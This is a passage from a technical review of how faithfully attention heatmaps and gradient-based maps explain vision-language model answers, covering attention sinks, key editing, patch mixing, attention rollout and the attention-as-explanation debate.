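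Kang and colleagues connected the bright patches in VLMs to the language model's attention sinks. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vectors of the irrelevant image tokens have extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, as does the vector of the start-of-text marker, a standard sink in language models. When they blocked attention from the text tokens to these visual sinks, the model's performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it significantly.

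### Ten models and one direction

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. (This is a different team from the one that studied cropping.) They measured attention in ten VLMs on V\*, where each question is about a small object with a known bounding box. For every layer, they averaged the attention from the question's tokens over heads, then divided each image token's attention by the total for the image. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object's box and its share was at least 100 times what it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. Qwen3-VL turns a V\* image into about 3,300 tokens, so a sink in that model gets at least 3% of the attention on the image.

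Seven of the ten models had strong sinks. In the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received between 24% and 81% of the in-image attention, although there were only one to five per image on average. In InternVL3-8B, they received about 2%. Replacing the question with a generic prompt left the set of sinks almost unchanged, which is why some methods remove the sinks by contrasting the maps from two prompts.

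The language model largely determines whether a VLM has sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models, and the sinks' share is 2% in the first and 24% in the second. Maps also differ by layer. *SAGE* (2026) shows one model's maps for three prompts. The early and final layers highlight nearly the same regions for all three, while the regions highlighted in the middle layers change with the prompt. Averaging over all layers mixes the two patterns.

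Zhang and colleagues found that a sink's key points in the same direction as the text sink's key. A query that matches the text sink therefore matches the image token as well. They measure the angle between the two keys with a centred cosine:

$$c_j = \frac{\langle a_j, b \rangle}{\|a_j\|\,\|b\|}, \qquad a_j = k_j - m, \qquad b = s - m$$

Here $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$, $s$ is the key of the text sink, and $m$ is the mean key of all the image tokens. Subtracting the mean removes what the image keys have in common. The result is 1 when the two keys point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

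This measure ranked sinks above other image tokens at least 99% of the time in all seven models with strong sinks. The overall size of a token's vector, which earlier work associates with sinks, also distinguished sinks well in the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral-12B. It was unreliable in the three Gemma-4 models and did worse than chance in two of them.

Two interventions on 20 images indicate that the sinks in the image draw attention because their keys share the text sink's direction. When Zhang and colleagues removed that direction from the sinks' keys in one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, the sinks' share of in-image attention fell from 68% to zero. Removing a random direction instead left it at 66%. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the in-image attention in the four models they tested.

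### Editing the keys

The same finding gives a way to clean the map. For every image token whose centred cosine exceeds 0.5, Zhang and colleagues change the key to

$$k_j - \left(\langle k_j, \hat{u} \rangle - \mathrm{median}_{j'} \langle k_{j'}, \hat{u} \rangle\right)\hat{u}$$

where $\hat{u}$ is a vector of length one along the text sink's key, and the median runs over all the image tokens. The edited key matches the text sink's direction only as well as a typical image token does. The token's value stays the same, so the edit removes its pull but keeps its content. If more than 2% of a layer's image tokens exceed the threshold, the edit skips that layer.

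The table gives the results on V\*. The second column is for the layer where the sinks are strongest, and each arrow points from the value before the edit to the value after it.

| Model | Sinks' share of in-image attention | Brightest image token is on the object | Text sink's share of the question's attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% |
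| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1% → 0% | not given | 68% → 65% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 66% | 0% → 0% | not given | 44% → 44% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 81% | 0% → 0% | not given | 39% → 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% | 28% → 23% | 63% → 63% | 68% → 61% |
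| InternVL3.5-2B | 8% | 60% → 59% | 65% → 65% | 64% → 61% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2% | 59%, almost no tokens to edit | 50% → 50% | 70% → 71% |

The first four models have strong sinks and use full attention, which lets every token attend to everything before it. After the edit, the attention the sinks had received went back to the text sink, and the object's attention stayed about the same, much as in the worked example. The brightest image token on Qwen3-VL-8B's map was never on the object before the edit, but was on it in 47% of the images afterwards. The edit left 99% of the answers unchanged.

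The brightest point on the original map could therefore disappear without changing the model's answer. A viewer who took that point as the reason for the answer would have been wrong in nearly every case. The sinks had little effect because their value vectors were small. In the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the in-image attention but contributed only 3% to 16% of the attention output's magnitude.

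The key edit leaves the sink tokens in place, so Zhang and colleagues also tried dropping them. From layer 20 onward, they kept only the quarter of Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens that received the most attention. The answers were identical whether they ranked tokens by the original map, which kept the sinks, or by the cleaned map, which dropped them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model lost three quarters of its image tokens either way and still gave the same answers. By layer 20 of 36, it may already have extracted the image information needed to answer.

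The experiments with the key edit used only two benchmarks, V\* and HR-Bench. Both consist of questions about fine details in large images, so the results are weak evidence of how the edit affects questions about a whole scene. The edit also needs more care in small models. Qwen3-VL-2B lost seven points of accuracy on V\* because the edit created a new sink in an early layer. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited restored its accuracy to within the variation between runs.

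Deleting the brightest tokens from the finished map is a poor substitute for the key edit, because brightness alone doesn't distinguish a sink from the evidence. In Qwen3-VL-8B, after every token above 100 times the uniform share was deleted, the brightest remaining token was on the object in 20% of images, compared with 45% for the key edit in the same layers. In InternVL3-8B, 85% of the tokens above that threshold were on the object, so deleting them made the map worse.

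A cleaner map helps with cropping. Zhang and colleagues let a model reason until its next-token prediction became uncertain, then gave it an enlarged crop of the region with the most attention. On V\*, crops from Qwen3-VL-8B's original map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for crops from the cleaned map. Across the seven models outside the Gemma-4 family and four benchmarks, cropping raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the original map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

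### Is the attention on sinks wasted?

Kang and colleagues treat the attention on sinks as a resource the model could use better. Their method moves 60% of it to other image tokens, but only in heads that already focus on the image. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on GQA, a test of reasoning about photographs, slightly, from 62.0 to 63.5. Most gains for the newer Qwen2-VL-7B were smaller. Applying the method to every head left LLaVA unable to produce responses, so some heads evidently depend on having a sink.

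Zhang and colleagues tried a similar redistribution on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times in the first model and doubled or tripled in the second, but accuracy on V\* stayed flat. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models, benchmarks and choice of heads differ. Still, since the extra attention didn't help, too little attention on the object probably wasn't what limited these models' accuracy.

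Gemma-4 is an exception to the claim that models ignore their sinks. Most of its layers use a sliding window, in which a token can attend only to a limited stretch of the text and image before it. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the image pushed the text sink out of the question's reach, and a few image tokens took its place. Shrinking the image so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window moved 37% to 49% of the question's attention to the text before the image. The strongest image token lost at least two thirds of its attention. (The smaller image was also coarser, which may explain part of the change.)

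These stand-ins have values of ordinary size, and they dominate the attention output of their layers. The key edit changed output probabilities much more in Gemma-4-12B than in the full-attention models, and it didn't clear the map. A bright sink in Gemma-4 can therefore strongly affect the computation, but that doesn't make it visual evidence for the answer, since the token seems to serve the same function as a meaningless text token elsewhere.

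### Borders and corners

Bright spots also appear more often in certain positions in the image. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) gave four VLMs 1,800 pairs of images and questions and averaged the attention over the generated tokens. They divided each region's share of the attention by its share of the patches, so a value of 1 means the region received the amount of attention its size would predict. The border region is the outermost ring of patches.

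| | Position of the highest patch | Value of the highest patch | Everything except the border | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | Top right corner | 7.79 | 0.82 | 1.50 |
| Nemotron-Omni | Top right corner | 3.86 | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Top left corner | 6.64 | 0.92 | 1.20 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Bottom left corner | 2.29 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| Regions marked by people | Away from the border | 1.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

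Attention peaks in a corner in all four models, whereas the regions that people marked as important for the question are mostly central. The effect is much weaker along the rest of the border. The border contains 16% of the patches on a 24 × 24 grid, so a value of 1.20, meaning 1.20 times an even share, would give it 19% of the attention.

These figures are averages over many images, so they can help in judging a single heatmap. If a model's attention peaks in the top-left corner for photographs of all kinds, a bright top-left corner in one heatmap is weak evidence about that photograph. But the bias towards borders may not make the answers worse. Berger and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a fixed rectangle in the centre of the image. Its mean score over 25 benchmarks was 63.4, compared with 63.5 for a version trained the same way but without any reward for where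 it attended.

### Some sinks contain useful information

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies of LLaVA have treated two kinds of sink as one. Some sinks arise in the language model. Others begin as high-norm tokens in the image encoder, like those Darcet and colleagues found, and keep attracting attention in the language model. The two kinds have extreme values at different positions in their vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a sink from the encoder receives on average 1.13% of the attention, a sink from the language model 1.27%, and an ordinary image token 0.15%.

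To find out what the encoder's sinks contain, Luo and colleagues isolated the image tokens from each other inside the language model and translated each one into words. Across 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the sinks strongly suggested "cat" or "person", while ordinary tokens did so far less. When given only the encoder's sinks, the model did well on questions about simple images as a whole. Removing those sinks and keeping everything else improved its performance on questions about details in complex images.

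*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) disputes part of this account. It reports that the language model makes little use of the encoder's sinks and that the language model's own visual sinks arise separately. Those separate sinks are almost identical across images before the language model's first layer, which suggests that they contain very little information about any particular image. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two models with the same encoder also suggests that the language model is the main source of the sinks. But neither result rules out Luo and colleagues' finding for LLaVA, which uses a different encoder.

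Answers to questions about objects, at least, rarely depend on high-norm tokens. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced these tokens in LLaVA-1.5, about three per picture, with an average image token. Afterwards, 5% of the model's descriptions left out an object it had previously mentioned, and none of its yes-or-no answers about objects changed. This fits Luo and colleagues' distinction between local and global information, since naming an object is a fairly local task. But if someone asks what kind of scene a photograph shows, a highlighted patch of empty sky could be a faithful part of the explanation, because its token may hold a summary of the whole picture.

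### When a token no longer describes its own patch

A heatmap colours each patch according to its token's attention, which assumes that the token still describes that patch. Because the encoder mixes information between patches, that assumption can be wrong in any heatmap.

The clearest example comes from Darcet and colleagues, who compared ordinary tokens with high-norm ones. A simple classifier identified a token's position in the image 42% of the time for ordinary tokens, but only 23% of the time for high-norm tokens. When they classified aircraft from a single token, accuracy was 17% with an ordinary token and 79% with a high-norm one. A high-norm token from a blank patch can therefore contain more information about the aircraft than about the patch.

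Experiments on charts provide evidence that mixing extends beyond these few tokens. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports interventions on image tokens at different layers of several models' encoders. In the earliest layer, changing only the tokens that contained data points succeeded every time, so those tokens held all the information for the task. In deeper layers, the information was generally spread across more tokens. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that the language model's own attention layers can further weaken the link between token and patch, and proposes a training method to preserve it.

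For objects in photographs, though, most of the information stays within about one patch of the object. Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens that covered a small object, about 13 of LLaVA-1.5's 576, after the encoder had mixed information between patches. The object disappeared from 33% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Also replacing the ring of tokens around it raised this to 72%, and adding a second ring raised it only to 77%. Some of the increase could come from replacing more tokens, but replacing a similar number of random ones had much less effect.

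Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar test on three models with two tasks: listing the objects in an image and drawing a box around a named object. They chose images in which the models stopped recognizing the object once an image editor had painted it out, so that the models couldn't identify it from the background alone.

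| Tokens replaced | Correct boxes, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Objects named, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Correct boxes, InternVL3.5-8B | Objects named, InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 58% | 73% | 83% |
| Object | 6% | 19% | 11% | 33% |
| Object and one ring around it | 1% | 11% | 4% | 24% |
| Random tokens, 8% of the image | 35% | 57% | 72% | 83% |

Without the object's tokens, the models almost completely lost the ability to draw a box around the object, which is strong evidence against heavy mixing. But they still named 19% to 33% of the objects. Given how Schaumlöffel and colleagues chose the images, some information about the objects had probably reached tokens outside them.

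In another test, replacing the tokens well inside the object but not its outer ones hardly reduced performance. An object's tokens therefore seem to contain much of the same information, so a bright patch on a dog's ear doesn't show that the ear in particular mattered.

In LLaVA-1.5, each patch is 14 pixels wide in a 336-pixel-wide image, so mixing between adjacent patches can explain a highlight that falls just beside an object. An isolated bright spot on the far side of the image is more likely to be an attention sink.

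## Does a large attention weight mean that the region influenced the answer?

Someone who points at the bright part of a heatmap and says "that's why the model answered 'brown'" is relying on an argument with several steps. People rarely spell it out, but it goes roughly like this:

1. An attention weight measures how much a text token reads from an image token.
2. The model uses what it reads.
3. What the model uses drives the answer.
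4. Therefore, the bright regions explain the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019) noticed in *Attention is not Explanation* that researchers were reading language models the same way, treating highly weighted words as responsible for the output. As far as Jain and Wallace knew, nobody had formally tested this. Each of the first three steps can fail, even when every image token still describes its own patch.

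### Three patches and one head

Suppose LLaVA is answering the question about the dog's colour, and a single head reads from three patches: a wall, the dog and a white pillow. The "push" in the table is how much a patch's value would add to the score for "brown" if the head gave that patch all its attention. Masking a patch means setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights so that they sum to one.

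| | Wall | Dog | Pillow | Score for "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Push | 0.01 | 2 | −1 | |
| Contribution (weight × push) | 0.007 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.307 |
| Weights with the wall masked | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Weights with the dog masked | 0.875 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.116 |
| Weights with the pillow masked | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.452 |

The heatmap would show a bright wall and a fairly dark dog. But the wall contributes almost nothing to the score, because its value is tiny. The amount a patch adds depends on both its weight and the size of its value.

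The pillow counts against "brown". Attention weights can't be negative, so a heatmap shows evidence against the answer as weak evidence for it.

Masking the wall more than triples the score, although the wall contributed only 0.007. This happens because the patches compete for a fixed total of attention. Without the wall, the dog's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.667. For a single head like this one, masking patch $j$ changes the score by

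$$\Delta_j = \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(s - v_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the patch's weight, $v_j$ its push and $s$ the original score. If a patch's push equals the score, masking it makes no difference, however large its weight.

The wall added almost nothing, yet masking it had a larger effect than masking either of the other patches. Masking it made "brown" more likely, which is the opposite of what the heatmap suggests.

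The result also depends on how much attention goes to text. Suppose the head gives 90% of its attention to a text sink with a value of zero and divides the remaining 10% among the patches in the same proportions as before. The score is then 0.0307. Masking the wall raises it only slightly, to 0.0323, because most of the freed attention goes to the sink, while masking the dog lowers it to −0.0095. The wall now matters least of the three patches, but the heatmap, once rescaled to 0–1, is identical to the one without the sink.

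### Correcting for the size of the values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a way to account for value size. They write a head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

They measure the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight alone. Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector, converted by the matrix $W^O$ into the format of the model's main vectors.

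This changed the interpretation of attention weights in BERT, a language model that gives large weights to the token separating two passages. The separator's vectors were short, and they tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words). The visual sinks described in the previous section are similar.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model, whose cross-attention runs from the English text to the German sentence. They matched each English word to the German word with either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector, then compared these matches with ones made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with vector lengths.

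The translation model also makes it harder to choose which row to display. At the position that predicts "student", the early layers attend to the German for the preceding word, "a", and the later layers attend to the German for "student". If a VLM behaves similarly, even the row for the position that predicts a word can partly show attention related to the previous word.

In the three-patch example, vector length would correctly make the dog the brightest patch. It would still count the pillow as positive, because a length is never negative. It would also count information irrelevant to the question, such as a long vector about the dog's position when the user asked about its colour.

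When there are several heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the heads' weighted vectors for each token before measuring the length, because vectors from different heads can cancel. If two heads attend strongly to the same patch but their weighted vectors are opposite, the patch contributes nothing, yet it still looks bright on the mean attention map.

### What happens to the information after a head reads it

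A head's output doesn't replace the vector of the token that reads. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the update in each layer, leaving out normalization, as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the sum of its previous vector, the combined output of the attention heads, and the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A residual connection carries the previous vector forward. If that vector already strongly favours "brown", the attention in this layer may change very little.

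Later layers can amplify the information an attention head takes from the image, cancel it or leave it unused. The model computes the weights in layer 5 before it runs layer 6, so a map of layer 5 would look the same in all three cases. Attention to the image can even make the answer worse. *Nüwa* (2026), a paper on discarding image tokens, reports that blocking the last token's attention to the image in later layers improved accuracy on RefCOCO, where the model has to locate an object from a description.

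### When the answer gets the image from the question

A heatmap for the word "brown" usually comes from the position that predicts "brown". But in a decoder like LLaVA's, the question's tokens also attend to the image, and later positions can attend to the question. Image information can therefore reach the answer even if the position that predicts it doesn't attend to the image.

Zhang and colleagues tested this route in LLaVA-1.5-13B with six types of question about photographs. They blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens, nine layers at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Blocking the last position from attending to the image had a negligible effect for most question types, but blocking it from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30% for questions such as whether a door is made of wood or metal.

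Blocking the question from attending to the image had the largest effect. Doing so in roughly the first five layers lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average. Most of this drop came from blocking attention to patches outside the objects the question mentioned, which suggests that the question's tokens first gather information from the whole scene. A second, smaller drop around layer 10 came mainly from blocking attention to the objects themselves.

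Blocking a route shows whether a model can manage without it, which isn't the same as whether the model normally uses it. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) test the two separately in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs of images with the same question but different correct answers. In the run on one image, they replaced the text tokens' vectors in every layer, except at the final position, with those from the run on the other image. The image tokens then supported one answer and the text tokens another, so the model's choice showed which it was relying on. In a separate test, they blocked the final position's attention to the image in all layers. The table shows the results for natural images.

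| Task | Answer follows image tokens | Answer follows text tokens | Change in accuracy with the final position blocked from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 96.7% | 3.3% | +1.4 points |
| Say how two objects are placed relative to each other | 8.6% | 91.4% | −1.5 points |
| Say where in the image an object is | 10.1% | 89.9% | +3.6 points |

When the model names an object, its final position normally gets information directly from the image. Blocking this direct route didn't make its answers worse, because the question's tokens also contained enough information about the image. The blocking test alone would have suggested that the direct route didn't matter.

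For the two spatial tasks, a heatmap made from the answer's position shows a route that the model hardly depends on. When Salazar and colleagues included a list of possible answers in the prompt, the model began to rely on the text tokens for naming an object too. These experiments cover only three simple tasks with one-word answers, so the model may work differently when it writes a long caption.

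The direct route does matter for some tasks. *Nüwa* reports that blocking the last token's attention to the image in layers 8 to 15 reduced the RefCOCO score to 2.01, but hardly affected performance on ordinary visual questions. This doesn't contradict Salazar and colleagues, whose location task required only a word such as "left". A few question tokens may well be enough to carry "left", but not a precise location.

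### Attention rollout

One response is to include the indirect routes in the map. Attention rollout, introduced by Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, multiplies the attention tables of successive layers:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I + \bar{A}^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

$\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the table for layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, with each token keeping half of what it had and taking the other half from attention. The entry of $R$ for a text token and an image token is the sum of the strengths of all paths between them through the layers, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

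For example, suppose a model has two layers with the same weights. The answer's position gives 0.02 of its attention to the image patch showing the dog, 0.10 to the patch showing the wall, 0.80 to the word "dog" in the question and 0.08 to itself. The word "dog" gives 0.80 to the dog patch and 0.20 to itself, and each patch attends only to itself. On the ordinary map, the wall is five times as bright as the dog. With rollout, the dog patch gets 0.18 and the wall patch 0.08, because 0.16 of the dog patch's 0.18 comes through the word "dog".

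Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicted whether the verb of a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced the words one at a time with a marker for an unknown word and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger pretrained model that judged a sentence's sentiment, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13, respectively.

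*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which proposes a competing method, objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout only with raw attention and did not test it on a benchmark that defines relevance independently of the model. The objection is reasonable, though a match with human judgements of relevance would be evidence that an explanation is plausible rather than faithful to the model.

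Rollout also keeps most of the problems of the maps it combines. It uses only the attention weights, so it would still favour the wall in the three-patch example. It averages over heads and assumes that attention and the residual connection always matter equally. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that rollout omits the values, the output matrices, normalization and the feed-forward networks, and they don't consider it a faithful attribution of the model's output.

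Multiplying many attention tables can also make the rows of the result nearly identical. Biccari and colleagues measure the largest difference between any two rows with

$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

and show that when $\kappa$ is small, every row is close to the average row. The rollout maps for "brown" and "dog" would then look almost the same, whatever the model had read for each word. In their experiments, $\kappa$ shrank with depth, but these were models that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and similar data. How far it shrinks in a VLM is an open question.

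Rollout has a further problem in decoders, where a token can't attend to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it in the multiplication stays there. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards early tokens, and they recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. In LLaVA, the image tokens run row by row from the top left, so an uncorrected rollout map would probably favour the top of the picture.

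### The dispute over attention as explanation

Most of these objections come from an argument about language models that began in 2019. Jain and Wallace studied models that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a recurrent network that read the text in both directions and then took a single attention-weighted average of its word vectors. They argued that if attention explains the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

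The average rank correlation between attention and gradients was weak, ranging from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets and classes. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order. Attention was also weakly correlated with how much the output changed when each word was removed. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention step, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

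Next, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights among the words often hardly affected the output. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that changed the output by no more than 0.01 in classification. In one negative film review, the model had attended mainly to "waste", but it gave essentially the same prediction when the weight was moved to "was". Changing the weights did affect the output in some cases, such as medical records of patients with diabetes, where the prediction depended on a few highly informative words.

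Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the rest of the model, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set weights to zero and rescaled the others, as in the three-patch example. Removing the most attended item usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights weren't meaningless. But in 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the model's decision.

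Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of importance until the decision changed. Ranking items by gradients often required fewer removals than ranking by attention. In models that didn't mix information between words before the attention step, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradients, or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) wrote the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but made two objections to the altered weights. First, they argued that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all the others, so weights chosen by hand for each text don't belong to any model that training would produce. Second, they argued that an answer can have more than one explanation, so finding different weights that lead to the same answer doesn't prove that the original weights explain nothing.

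In experiments supporting their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the learned weights with equal ones. This hardly affected performance on some datasets. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that such datasets can't be used to settle the question, because the model doesn't need attention to perform well on them.

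They also trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. The imitation succeeded, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately. Finally, they gave fixed weights to a simple classifier that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter for the task.

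The reply gives good reason not to treat every set of adversarial weights as a rival explanation. It gives less support to the claim that the words with large weights drove the output. If shuffling the weights leaves the prediction unchanged, the prediction didn't depend on which words had the large weights, even if no trained model would produce the shuffled weights. The simple classifier shows that the weights are useful to another model, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that their results should give pause to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

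Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why shuffling changed so little. In these models, the prediction is a weighted average of the scores the classifier would give each word's vector alone. The recurrent network had spread the evidence so widely that most words had nearly the same score. On the news articles, a single word's vector gave the predicted class a probability of 0.887 on average. In terms of the masking formula, every $v_j$ was close to $s$, so the weights made almost no difference.

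Tutek and Šnajder then trained the network to keep each vector close to the word it came from. The single-word probability fell to 0.615. Shuffling the attention weights now lowered the F1 score by 14.6 points instead of 3.9, while the model's score without shuffling dropped by only about one point. So the faithfulness of attention depends partly on how the network is trained, though they add that their changes don't make attention foolproof.

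### From recurrent models to VLMs

The 2019 results come mainly from small recurrent models, and the tests changed a single layer of attention. Serrano and Smith note that they didn't test multi-head attention or self-attention, both of which VLMs use. The effect sizes therefore don't apply to VLMs, and neither does the finding that the weights can be shuffled almost freely. When Kang and colleagues moved attention away from the sinks in every head of LLaVA, the model could no longer produce responses.

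The later paper *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) suggests that the type of attention matters too. They measured how much information each attended vector contained about the output. The weights matched this information more closely with additive attention, which scores vectors with a small network, than with scaled dot-product attention, the type used in VLMs. However, in their classification models, the dot-product version had no query that depended on the input. When weights were nearly equal, their order was unreliable, which is a particular concern for heatmaps scaled to 0–1.

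The reasons behind the 2019 results also apply to VLMs. A head's output still depends on values as well as weights, and the image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model attends to them, much as the recurrent networks mixed information between words. In most respects, attention was easier to use as an explanation in the older models, because their classifier received only one attention-weighted average. No residual connection bypassed that average, and no later layer could undo it. A VLM has many heads and layers, and image information can also reach the answer through the question tokens.

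## How do gradient-based maps differ from attention maps?

An attention map doesn't depend on which word the viewer wants explained. At the position where LLaVA chooses between "brown" and "white", the model computes its attention weights before it scores the possible next words, so both words have the same map.

A gradient-based map starts from the model's score for one chosen word, so "brown" and "white" get different maps. The gradient is the set of derivatives of that score with respect to quantities inside the model, such as the attention weights. Each derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that quantity rose slightly. Its sign shows whether the score would rise or fall, which separates evidence for the word from evidence against it.

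### The three patches again

The head in the earlier example reads from a wall, a brown dog and a white pillow. Its score for "brown" is $s = \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $a_j$ is the attention weight on patch $j$ and $v_j$ is that patch's push. The derivative of $s$ with respect to $a_j$ is $v_j$, so multiplying the attention weight by its gradient gives the patch's contribution, $a_j v_j$.

| | Wall | Dog | Pillow |
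|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 0.01 | 2 | −1 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.007 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| The same, with negatives set to zero | 0.007 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gradient with respect to the query–key score | −0.21 | 0.34 | −0.13 |
| Change in $s$ after masking the patch | +0.69 | −0.42 | +0.15 |

The wall is the brightest patch on the attention map but almost dark on the gradient-based map. If the gradients for "white" were 0.01, −1 and 2, multiplying them by the attention weights would give 0.007, −0.2 and 0.2, and the pillow would be brightest.

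The fifth row shows the gradient with respect to the query–key scores, which are the inputs to the softmax. This gradient is $a_j(v_j - s)$, and it is clearly negative for the wall. Raising the wall's query–key score would take attention away from the dog, which lowers the score for "brown". Attention × gradient misses this competition because it treats each weight as if it could change alone. Both calculations are correct, but attention × gradient measures what the wall's value added, while the fifth row measures the effect of attending to the wall more.

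For this head, reversing the sign of the fifth row and dividing by $1-a_j$ gives the exact effect of masking. So the gradient gets the direction of the effect right for every patch but understates its size, most of all where the attention weight is large. It ranks the dog above the wall, and masking reverses that order. The results differ because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and removing 70% of a head's attention is a large change. In a full VLM, which has many nonlinear layers after the head, no simple factor corrects the difference.

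### Grad-CAM

The best-known gradient map comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. They designed it for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid that records where some visual pattern occurs. For a chosen output score $y$, Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k F^k_{ij}\right)$$

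where $F^k$ is feature map $k$ and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The average gradient $\alpha_k$ estimates how much that pattern favours the output, and the heatmap $M$ is the sum of the feature maps weighted by these averages. The output can be anything differentiable, including a word in a caption or the answer to a question. One forward pass and a partial backward pass are enough.

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because negative cells probably belong to other categories, and because the maps localized objects less well without this step. Those are good reasons if the goal is to find the dog, but the step also removes the pillow from the map. An explanation should include the pillow, because it is the only evidence against "brown" and might be why the model was unsure.

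A VLM's decoder has no convolutional layer, so researchers have adapted Grad-CAM in different ways. Chefer and colleagues apply it to the heads of the last attention layer. *DEX-AR* multiplies the image tokens' vectors by their gradients and adds up the positive products. Results labeled "Grad-CAM" in different papers can therefore come from different computations.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

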